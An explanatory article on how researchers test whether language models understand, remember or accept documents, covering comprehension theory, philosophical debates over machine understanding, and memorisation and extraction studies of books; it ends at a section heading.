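# Do Language Models Understand the Documents They Are Trained On or Given, and How Is It Measured?

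## Two ways a document reaches a model, and three levels of taking it in

A large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. People use these models to summarise contracts, answer questions about reports and follow long sets of written rules, and in each case they assume that the model has taken in a document. Researchers test that assumption in several ways, and the results do not always agree, because a model that can repeat a passage may still fail a simple question about it. Philosophers also dispute whether a machine can understand anything. The tests are easier to judge with some background on how a document gets into a model and on what psychologists learned about human reading decades before these models existed.

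Take an invented notice about a port that does not exist:

> Mira Dahl was harbour master of Orsel from 2021 to 2024, succeeding Tomas Reyk. Only the harbour master may close the port. The port was closed on 9 May 2022. Reports that the lighthouse was sold are false.

### Tokens, weights and activations

A model receives this notice as numbers rather than as letters or words. The machine learning author Sebastian Raschka explains that a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of whole words would lack a rare name such as Reyk, so tokenizers also include smaller pieces. Each token has an ID number, and the model turns each ID into a list of numbers it can compute with. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives the length of a Claude token as about 3.5 English characters, which makes the Orsel notice about 60 tokens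 long.

All the model does with these tokens is predict the next one. Binghamton University's *How AI Actually Works* describes how the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process. After "Mira Dahl was harbour", a competent model puts a high probability on "master".

The weights are numbers that determine how that calculation goes. A large model has billions of them, and after training they stay the same whatever text comes in. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes from a particular text on the way to a prediction, so they change with the text. Some researchers use small classifiers called probes to look for a document's content directly in the activations.

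### A document in training

During training, a program feeds the model a text and compares each prediction with the token that really follows. The loss is the size of the error. For a text of n tokens, the usual formula is

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability that the model gave to that token on the basis of the ones before it. Suppose that after "succeeding Tomas" the model gives "Reyk" a probability of 2 percent (and treat the name as a single token). With natural logarithms, that position adds 3.9 to the sum. The program then calculates, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and shifts each weight a tiny amount that way. If "Reyk" now gets 5 percent, the same position adds only 3.0.

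Training then moves on to the next text, and the model keeps no copy of the notice. Anything it retains about Mira Dahl is stored as small differences in a great many weights, and later texts shift those weights again. A *trained document* is one whose text adjusted the weights but is absent from the input when somebody tests the model. Most trained documents go in during pretraining, which uses an enormous general collection of text. Developers can add others afterwards by *fine-tuning*, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set.

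The loss rewards only a higher probability for each next token, in the order they appear in the notice, and does not check whether the model can work out who closed the port. If the model becomes able to answer such questions, that ability is a by-product. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial for users, likewise describes the facts that models can recite as a side effect of learning to predict text.

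Memorisation is a very large side effect of training. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, note that an English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while developers train models such as Meta's Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. They also point to cases in which a model memorised a training example after only a handful of exposures. They want models that predict words the way human readers do, so this memorisation is a defect for their purposes.

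### A document in the prompt

The other way is to put the document in the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. This does not change the weights. The network computes activations from the notice's tokens, and these influence the answer through a mechanism called attention. For each token, the network builds a new representation by averaging its representations of the earlier tokens, giving each a share that depends on the content. If the question is whom Mira Dahl succeeded, "Reyk" can get a large share even when thousands of words separate the notice from the question.

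This store does not fade as the text goes on, which is its biggest difference from a person's memory. Oh and Linzen report that when a passage occurs twice in a text, models give the words of the second occurrence probabilities close to one, while human readers predict them much less well. A *prompted document* is therefore one that the model can consult word for word while it answers, though it may not use the right words.

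The limit on this route is the context window, the most text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic equates with about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When a conversation nears the limit, the app has Claude summarise everything so far and replaces the original with the summary. Claude then works from the summary, which may leave out details.

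Some features that look like learning, such as web search and memory, also work by adding text to the prompt, without changing the model's weights. An assistant that "remembers" a user's preference from an earlier conversation has usually written a note, which the software inserts into the new conversation before the user's first message.

Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* shows both routes in a complete small language model written in 200 lines of Python, with one loop for training and another for inference, the stage at which the trained model generates text. Asking about the notice without supplying it is a *closed-book* test, and asking with the notice in the prompt is an *open-book* test. Forgetting the text can explain a failure only in the closed-book test, where the tester then has to find out whether the model never learned the fact or the question failed to prompt the model to recall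 it.

### Kintsch's three levels

It is still unclear what a good answer on either exam would show. The American psychologist Walter Kintsch studied the equivalent problem in people for much of his career, and *Comprehension*, a handbook chapter by Kintsch and Rawson, describes the levels of processing he distinguished. At the lowest level is the text's surface wording. The *textbase* is the reader's record of the meaning the text expresses, independent of its wording: the individual statements, the links between them and the topics they form together. The *situation model* is the reader's picture of the situation the text describes, which the reader builds by combining the text with prior knowledge.

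Kintsch and Rawson give the example of a lesson about the heart. Two sentences explain that blood can flow from the atria down into the ventricles because the walls between them have valves that open in one direction, like trapdoors. A pupil might reproduce these sentences by rote, and might even report correctly that they were about valves. But a pupil who has no picture of where the chambers lie cannot make correct inferences about how the heart works, and Kintsch and Rawson conclude that such a reader does not really understand the text.

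*Sentence Memory* (Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues, 1990) describes an experiment by Susan Zimny that tells these levels apart using only yes-or-no answers. Zimny wrote 18 short texts about routine events, such as a man named Nick going to the movies. People read them and then judged whether they had seen certain sentences before. Some sentences came straight from the text. Others were paraphrases with a word or two changed, inferences that readers reliably draw but the text didn't state, or new sentences that merely suited the context.

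The differences between these acceptance rates show what readers remember. If readers accept original sentences more often than paraphrases, they must remember the wording. If they accept paraphrases more often than inferences, they remember what the text said as distinct from what merely follows from it. Readers also mistakenly recognise inferences they never read, and they do so more often than they accept new sentences that only fit the theme, which is evidence for a situation model.

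Readers remembered the wording only when tested immediately after reading. Their memory for the textbase weakened over four days but did not disappear, and their memory for the situation stayed high throughout. Kintsch and colleagues warn that this pattern depends on the material and the task, and that people sometimes remember wording for a long time. There is even less reason to expect the same pattern in a language model, because its training directly rewards exact wording.

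Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2020), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, applied the scheme to tests for machines. In their sample passage, a princess climbs out of a tower while her mother is asleep and ends up in a forest. They place "Who climbed out of the castle?" at the surface level because a reader only has to find the subject of one sentence. "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" belongs to the textbase because the reader has to connect several sentences, although they concede that a reader might get it right just by looking for a place name. "What would happen if her mother was not sleeping?" belongs to the third level because the passage doesn't contain the answer, so a reader has to imagine the situation and change it. They judged that most test collections of the time did not test this level well.

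### What the reader already knew

Since a situation model includes the reader's own knowledge, a comprehension score partly measures that knowledge. The best-known demonstration is Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie's baseball study, *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text* (1988). Recht and Leslie sorted 64 seventh- and eighth-grade pupils into four groups of 16 by reading ability (good or poor) and knowledge of baseball (high or low). Every pupil silently read a 625-word account of half an inning. After each of its five parts, the pupil re-enacted the play with wooden figures on a model field and retold it aloud. The researchers had divided the text into 197 ideas and counted how many each pupil retold.

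| | Knew much about baseball | Knew little about baseball |
|---|---|---|
| Good readers | 131.5 | 68.4 |
| Poor readers | 113.8 | 48.4 |

In either row, readers who knew the game retold over 60 more ideas than readers who did not. Poor readers who knew baseball retold 45 more ideas than good readers who did not. Recht and Leslie concluded that knowledge of a subject can make up for poor readers' generally low reading ability.

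That conclusion is stronger than the data support. In Seidenberg Reading's *Some context on context* (2020), Mark Seidenberg and Molly Farry-Thorn point out that the study found no statistically reliable effect of reading ability, but that failing to find an effect in groups of 16 doesn't prove there is none. The researchers had also left out the pupils with the weakest vocabulary, which narrowed the contrast between good and poor readers. Good readers are ahead by 18 to 20 ideas in both columns of the table, and a larger sample might have confirmed the difference. The study can't show whether knowledge or reading skill matters more, but it did find a very large effect of knowledge, which the critics accept.

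An older experiment by Bransford and Johnson, which Seidenberg Reading also describes, supports the same point. People heard a passage about balloons, a closed window and a broken wire, and understood little of it even though the words were ordinary. Those who saw a picture of the scene before hearing it understood and recalled the passage better. Seeing the picture afterwards did not have that effect.

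This is a serious practical problem for language models, because a model trained on trillions of words may correctly answer questions about a famous treaty or novel even if it hasn't taken in the copy under test. An invented document removes most of that advantage, since no earlier text mentions Mira Dahl of Orsel. The model can still use general knowledge, and it should, because any reader needs to know what succeeding someone means and that May 2022 falls between 2021 and 2024.

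### Six questions about Orsel

The notice is short, but it supports a test item of every kind that matters here.

1. Continuing the wording: supply "Mira Dahl was harbour master of Orsel from" and see whether the model goes on with "2021 to 2024, succeeding Tomas Reyk."
2. A direct question: "Whom did Mira Dahl succeed as harbour master of Orsel?" (Tomas Reyk.)
3. A reworded question: "Who ran Orsel's port just before Mira Dahl took over?" (Tomas Reyk.)
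4. A reversed question: "Who succeeded Tomas Reyk as harbour master of Orsel?" (Mira Dahl.)
5. An inference: "Who closed the port of Orsel on 9 May 2022?" (Mira Dahl.)
6. The status of a claim: "Was the lighthouse at Orsel sold?" (According to the notice, no.)

Items 2, 3 and 4 are about the same fact. The reworded question uses different words but still goes from Dahl to Reyk, while the reversed question starts from Reyk and keeps the original words. If a model passes one item and fails another, the likely reason is the form of the question.

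The reader has to combine three of the four sentences to infer the answer, because no single sentence contains it. The inference also assumes that whoever closed the port was allowed to, so a cautious reader might answer "presumably Mira Dahl", and a fair marker would accept that.

The lighthouse question is harder to assign to one of Kintsch's levels. The denial is part of the textbase, so a reader who remembers only the phrase "the lighthouse was sold" will answer incorrectly. But a reader can also understand the denial without believing it. Kintsch's levels describe what a reader has understood, and accepting a claim is a further step.

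A model can also answer each item correctly by a shortcut, partly because the notice names only two people. A careful tester therefore asks the same questions before the model has been trained on the notice or given it, and uses many notices.

| Kind of test | Level it addresses | A way to pass without reaching that level |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing the wording | Surface wording | Guessing a stock phrase or a likely date |
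| Direct question | Textbase | Matching the question's words to the notice's words |
| Reworded question | Textbase, apart from the wording | Picking the name that is not in the question |
| Reversed question | Textbase, apart from the order of the wording | Picking the name that is not in the question |
| Inference | Situation model | Naming the most prominent person in the notice |
| Status of a claim | Textbase for the denial; belief lies outside the three levels | A habit of answering "no" |

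## What it would mean for a model to understand a document

Suppose a model answers all six questions about Orsel correctly, and the tester has ruled out every shortcut. Some philosophers would still deny that it understood the notice, for reasons unrelated to the quality of its answers. Others hold that understanding a text is just being able to use it correctly. A third group would want to look inside the model before deciding.

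### Symbols without meaning

The best-known denial that a program can understand what it reads is older than language models. It concerned programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. A person asked whether he ate the hamburger says no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they stored a description of what normally happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understood the story.

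Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagines doing a computer program's work by hand. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, the first batch contains background knowledge, the second is a story and the third is a set of questions about it. With good enough rules, his replies are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands only the English stories. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

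According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the room, and the whole system, including the rule book and the stores of symbols, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that the story was about a hamburger. Someone could insist that the man now contains a second system that does understand Chinese. Searle fairly objects that the only evidence for this system is the quality of the answers, and whether good answers show understanding is the point in dispute. But Searle's own evidence is the man's report that he understands nothing, and if two systems did share a head, that report would be evidence about only one of them.

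Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says his own French is better than his German, but he holds that a computer understands nothing. In a 2010 restatement quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he argues that computation consists only of formal operations on symbols (syntax), and that these alone can't produce the contents that thoughts have (semantics). No test score could count against this argument, because the thought experiment assumes perfect answers from the start. For the same reason, the argument can't help someone judge whether one model understands a contract better than another.

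In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) distinguish the form of language, which is its observable side, such as marks on a page, from its meaning. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent that a speaker can use e to convey. To understand an expression is to get from e to i. They argue that a system trained on form alone has no way to learn which intents go with which expressions, because it never sees the intents.

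"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!" and seem convincing, because A supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has never connected the words "stick" and "bear" with the things they refer to, so it has no useful advice.

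Searle assumes the room always answers perfectly, while Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models handle such written emergencies far better. This doesn't directly refute their argument, which applies only to systems trained only to predict strings, because many current models also learn from images and from feedback on their answers. But it does make the octopus thought experiment a less reliable guide to where text-trained systems will fail.

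Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue against the assumption that words get their meaning from the objects they refer to. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" have meanings, but neither refers to an actual object. Even "postage stamp" is less tied to objects than it seems. People can imagine stamps that are made of clear glass, larger than a house, or only online, and still recognise them as stamps, because a stamp is roughly whatever you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. This account, called *conceptual role* theory, holds that a concept's meaning lies mostly in its relations to other concepts, as the meaning of "stamp" does in its relations to payment, letters and delivery.

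Text carries much information about those relations because people with the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning the relations from text to working out gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, which is possible because gravity produced the movement. They also cite Abdou and colleagues, who found that a model trained on text recovered important parts of the geometry of colour space, meaning which colours are close to which. They concede that the octopus doesn't know some things, such as what a coconut looks like. But they treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, so they think the octopus has an incomplete concept of a coconut rather than none.

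Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that words refer to things but deny that each speaker has to establish that link personally. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument with the example of the mathematician Peano. People today can refer to him without having met him because they belong to a community that has used his name since he was alive. A model trained on that community's writing may inherit the ability to refer to him in the same way.

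Part of this dispute is irrelevant when the document is invented. Mira Dahl doesn't exist, so human readers of the notice can't pick her out of a crowd any more than a model can. People can still dispute whether the model has the ordinary concepts that the notice uses, such as closing a port.

Researchers disagree about whether language models can understand language. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes more recent sceptics. Yildirim and Paul, for example, credit models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions, but not with a human kind of conceptual understanding.

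### Understanding as use

On the functional view, understanding is a matter of what a reader can do. Someone who understands the Orsel notice can answer questions about it, follow its rule about closing the port and notice when a later letter contradicts it. Some readers can do more of this than others, so understanding comes in degrees and a tester can measure it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a related account of belief, beginning with *Intentional Systems* (1971). To take the *intentional stance* towards something is to treat it as a rational agent. The observer works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, then predicts that it will act rationally on them. Anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts is an intentional system, "whatever its innards", as Dennett writes in an abstract reproduced in PsychTable's *Intentional Stance*.

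Suppose developers fine-tune a model on the notice, and an observer assumes the model now believes that only the harbour master may close the port. The observer can then predict that a storm plan drafted by the model will leave closure to the harbour master, and that the model will question a closure order signed by a deputy. If such predictions keep coming true, the model believes the rule on Dennett's account. If the model states the rule when asked but ignores it everywhere else, assuming that it believes the rule helps the observer predict very little. Researchers rely on this idea when they measure belief depth, which is how far an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge.

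The usual complaint is that the definition is too broad. As Stephen Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object qualifies if we can usefully predict it this way, and whether it *really* has beliefs no longer matters. Searle thinks we are speaking metaphorically when we say that a thermostat perceives something, and that we find the metaphor natural because we made the thermostat for our own purposes.

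*The intentional stance*, a philosophy handout from Lancaster University, sets out another objection. Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone would not need to attribute beliefs to us, so perhaps our beliefs exist only from the point of view of a less capable observer. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss objective patterns in human behaviour that show up only from the intentional stance. Engineers are in a somewhat similar position with language models, since a computer can calculate every output from the weights and the input. By Dennett's reasoning, this does not prove that a model has no beliefs.

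### Why the mechanism might matter

If internal workings don't matter, a machine that looked up its replies in a large enough memorised table could count as understanding a document. Philosophers call this imaginary machine a Blockhead, after Ned Block, who described it in 1981. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) draw on studies of language models' internal workings to argue that the models are more than Blockheads.

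On one account, understanding is a grasp of connections and comes in three kinds, including conceptual and state-of-the-world understanding. *Conceptual understanding* connects different descriptions of the same thing. In Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found an internal pattern that became active for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes. A small model trained on written move lists from the board game Othello developed an internal record of the board. When researchers altered that record, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. The record resembles Kintsch's situation model, though for a very small world.

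*Principled understanding* connects facts through a rule. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition modulo 113, in which totals wrap round as they do on a clock, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. At first the network memorised its training examples and did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 percent. They found that it had learned to represent numbers as angles and add the rotations. The network answered the training sums equally well before and after this change, so a test using only those sums would not have shown the difference.

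Large models still use crude methods alongside better ones. Beckmann and Queloz describe them as a "motley mix" of memorised text, rules of thumb and general procedures running in parallel. One study found a circuit inside a model that handled the form of logical arguments correctly, but mechanisms that responded to the arguments' content could override it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than an equally valid one about apples being fruit. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that we can't tell from good answers, even across a wide range of tasks, which kind of mechanism produced them.

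People use rules of thumb too, and we credit them with understanding without examining their brains. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can override their rules of thumb and look for simpler principles. This is a reasonable answer about trust, but it doesn't explain why an ordinary exam can test a person's understanding.

### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions will expose the mistake.

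Mancoridis and colleagues formally define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each relevant piece of text valid (1) or invalid (0), with f\* as the correct interpretation. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people can have, and F_l the set that language models can have. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by having f\*. If F_l equals F_h, the same questions also test whether a model has f\*. If models can misunderstand the concept in ways that people can't, a model may answer them all correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of legend.

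"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model first defined the concept, and this definition served as the keystone. The model then had to use the concept by judging whether an example was genuine, writing a new example under set constraints, and editing an example so that it did or didn't qualify. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

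The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. The first three rows of the table cover only the cases where the definition was correct.

| Measure | Reported score | Share of cases that went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judging examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Writing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Disagreeing with its own earlier example | 0.22 | 11% |
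| Disagreement when grading its own answers | 0.62 | 31% |

The two columns differ because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled some scores so that 1 would mean guessing on a yes-or-no question. The last two rows come from separate tests on nine models. In one, a model produced an example or non-example of a concept and later classified it. In the other, it wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded its own answers, including some with deliberate errors. Mancoridis and colleagues treat the last figure as a lower bound because a model may also approve its own mistakes.

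The blog post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't establish understanding even in people. It also criticises the paper for having no human comparison group and for doubling scores, though the post wrongly halves the writing and editing figures as well. The first two objections are strong. Mancoridis and colleagues did try requiring correct classifications as well as a correct definition, and later performance improved only modestly. For human performance, though, they offer hand-picked examples of mistakes that people would not make, which can't show how often people would fail the same tasks.

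The detailed results also suggest that a model could fail some tasks through poor bookkeeping even if it understood the concept. Gemini 2.0 failed every game theory writing task, while Claude 3.5 made no mistakes when writing or editing examples of psychological bias. Some of the game theory tasks asked for a table of payoffs in which every number was different and an exact number of outcomes met a condition.

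These models are now old, but *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) found a similar gap between how well newer models recognised a character's state of mind and how well they applied that knowledge to the character's behaviour. On one set of stories, a Llama model scored 99.4 percent on recognition and 27.5 percent on application. On other sets the gap was small or even reversed. Interventions recovered part of the lost accuracy, so at least some of the failures came from the model not using an ability it had.

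Tests can still be useful. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) compares giving a model a human test to putting a heart monitor on a robot, which may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) also warns against reusing human tests as they are, but defends tests of model capabilities as long as a theory connects the score to the ability. Tests of document understanding should therefore check directly whether a model can use what the document says. For example, a model that can recite Orsel's rule about closures should also have to write the storm plan.

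### Understanding, remembering and accepting

A good test has to distinguish understanding a claim from remembering it and accepting it, which people often confuse. Understanding a claim means grasping what it says and what would follow if it were true. Remembering it means having it available later without the text. Accepting it means treating it as true in one's own reasoning and actions.

A model with the notice in its prompt can understand it for the length of a conversation and retain nothing afterwards. Retention without understanding also happens, as with the pupil who learns the heart lesson by rote. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment by Merullo and colleagues that partly separates understanding from retention inside a model. Merullo's team removed components of the weights that mattered little to the model's average performance across many texts. The model got worse at reciting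 text verbatim and answering closed-book questions, but largely kept its ability to answer open-book questions and reason logically.

Accepting a claim is also separate from understanding it. A historian can explain a forged letter in detail without believing it, and a model can correctly report what a conspiracy pamphlet claims while rejecting all of it. Many people also accept E = mc² without understanding it well. A model that wrongly says the Orsel lighthouse was sold may have misread the denial, forgotten it, or understood it but believed another source. The tester can narrow down the cause by also asking what the notice says about the lighthouse, both open-book and closed-book.

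### A working criterion

A model can reasonably be said to have fully absorbed a document if it uses the content correctly under any wording, draws the inferences the content supports, and keeps track of each claim's status and source. Status means whether the document asserts a claim, denies it, orders it, or only reports that someone said it. Source means which document the claim came from and who makes it there. If a second notice announced that the Orsel lighthouse had been sold after all, a model that had absorbed both notices could tell which claim came from which notice.

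A model can meet this standard without reproducing the document's exact wording or accepting its claims. The standard applies both to documents in the training data and to documents given in the prompt, although the model must also remember those it was trained on. People rarely meet the standard for a long report, so in practice the useful question is how close a model comes.

Searle would reject the criterion because the man in the room could meet it in Chinese without understanding the language. Bender and Koller would reject it for systems trained only on form, which they would also expect to fail it eventually. Dennett's view fits the criterion best. Beckmann and Queloz would accept a pass as evidence of understanding, but would want to know whether general mechanisms or many shortcuts had produced it. Piantadosi and Hill would also look beyond the answers, because they think meaning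 depends on how a system's internal states relate to each other.

Mancoridis and colleagues would object, on more practical grounds, that nobody can test every wording and every inference, and that correct answers to the questions asked are weaker evidence about the untested ones for a model than for a person. A tester can partly make up for this by drawing the questions from the work the model will do with the document.

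## Repeating the text word for word

A model's ability to recite a document is the easiest thing to test. It has also drawn particular attention because a model that reproduces its training data can leak private information or infringe copyright.

The tester splits a passage from a document the model was trained on into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether the model continues with the suffix. The first of the six Orsel questions is a small test of this kind.

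Repeating a passage word for word is evidence of memorization only if the prompt doesn't already contain the text to be repeated. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that it had never seen. The model did equally well on both sets because it only had to copy the text in the prompt.

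### Scoring a continuation

The yes-or-no version of the test uses greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token, so the same prefix always produces the same continuation. The passage counts as memorised if that continuation exactly matches the suffix, usually for 50 tokens. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standard measure in research and in developers' release reports.

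A single near miss is enough to fail. Suppose that after "from 2021 to 2024," the model gives "replacing" a probability of 50 percent and "succeeding" 45 percent. Greedy decoding picks "replacing", and the model fails. In ordinary use, software usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same model would write the correct word almost half the time. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, pointed out that greedy decoding can underestimate memorisation in this way, and proposed measuring the probability of the whole suffix instead. For a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, that is

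P = p(x₅₁ | x₁ … x₅₀) × p(x₅₂ | x₁ … x₅₁) × … × p(x₁₀₀ | x₁ … x₉₉)

The tester can calculate this probability, P, without generating any text, by running the full passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of each true next token in the suffix. The training loss uses the same probabilities, so if L is the average loss over the 50-token suffix, then P = e^(−50L). A long passage is therefore likely only when the loss on it is close to zero.

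| Average probability per token | Probability of all 50 tokens | Average number of attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 60% | 1.7 |
| 0.90 | about 0.5% | 190 |
| 0.87 | about 0.1% | 1,060 |

(The average here is the geometric mean, the value that gives the same product when multiplied by itself 50 times.)

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues count a passage as memorised if P is at least 0.1 percent, or one success in a thousand attempts. Few unfamiliar passages would reach the required average of 87 percent per token, because ordinary prose offers a choice of words at almost every step. To check the threshold, they ran Llama 3.1 models on books published after the models were trained. In the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, P was at least a trillion times smaller than the threshold for every passage except the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

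### Two hundred books

Copyright lawsuits are about particular books, so an average over a whole training set is of limited use. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues took 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers are known to have used for training. They chose half at random, and the other half included famous titles, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta. They tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

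For each book, the researchers took a passage of 100 tokens and calculated how likely the model was to produce the second half given the first. They then moved ten characters forward and repeated the calculation. *The Great Gatsby* gives about 27,000 overlapping passages this way. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one second half whose probability is above a chosen threshold. The table compares the first *Harry Potter* novel with *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

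| Model | Book | Coverage at P ≥ 1% | Coverage at P ≥ 10% | Coverage at P ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

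Most of the 200 books, like *Sandman Slim*, have hardly any coverage in most models. Averages hide the exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from Books3, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. Coverage of the same book also differs between models of similar size that all had Books3 in their training data. For *The Alchemist*, it was 49 percent in Llama 3.1 70B, 4 percent in DeepSeek V1 67B and 6 percent in Qwen 2.5 72B.

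Repetition explains some of this memorisation, since many websites copy and quote popular books. The seven largest models all memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both contain lines that are widely quoted online. A model may reproduce such lines without having trained on the book.

The coverage test supplies the correct preceding text for every suffix, so high coverage doesn't mean that a model can produce a whole book in one go. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested this separately by giving Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, and having it continue from its own output. They used a method that looks for the most probable continuation overall. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so their program added the next chapter heading. The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity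 score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph.

They call this an extreme case, and the model would not reproduce most of the other books they tested like this. Even this result is evidence only about the surface wording, the lowest of Kintsch's levels. Llama 3.1 may well understand the plot of *Harry Potter*, but a tester would have to ask it questions about the plot to find out.

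### How context and training format change the score

The amount of memorisation a tester finds also depends on the test. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5 percent of *Beloved* with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prefixes. The weights were the same both times, but the longer prefixes gave the model more context.

Unrelated text in the prompt can also affect how likely a model is to repeat a passage. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested 50,000 web passages on three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They calculated the probability of each 32-token suffix with only its prefix in the prompt, then with a related document before the prefix, and then with an unrelated one. Many passages stayed above the researchers' probability threshold in all three cases, especially when the prefix was long. Most of those that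 crossed the threshold had started close to it. Adding a document usually reduced the number of passages above the threshold, but it also raised some above it.

The threshold was a log probability of −16, or about one chance in 9 million. That is far looser than 0.1 percent, so many of these passages would rarely appear in practice. The result still shows that testing with only bare prefixes misses some of what a model has stored.

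The training format also matters. Some developers train models partly on a fill-in-the-middle task, which moves a passage from the middle of a text to the end so that the model learns to predict it from the text around it. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), von Arx and Dieudonné compare this with ordinary left-to-right training. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on the same data, which included book excerpts repeated up to 128 times. The models did almost equally well on eight general benchmarks.

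At the 0.1 percent threshold, the left-to-right model had memorised 3,279 passages of 32 tokens and the fill-in-the-middle model 2,230. But the fill-in-the-middle model was slightly ahead when partial matches counted, and it also recalled more of the excerpts it had seen 128 times. On longer passages, it needed more repetitions to overtake the left-to-right model. Which model remembers more therefore depends on how long a passage the tester asks for and how exactly the output must match.

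### Completing text that was not in the training data

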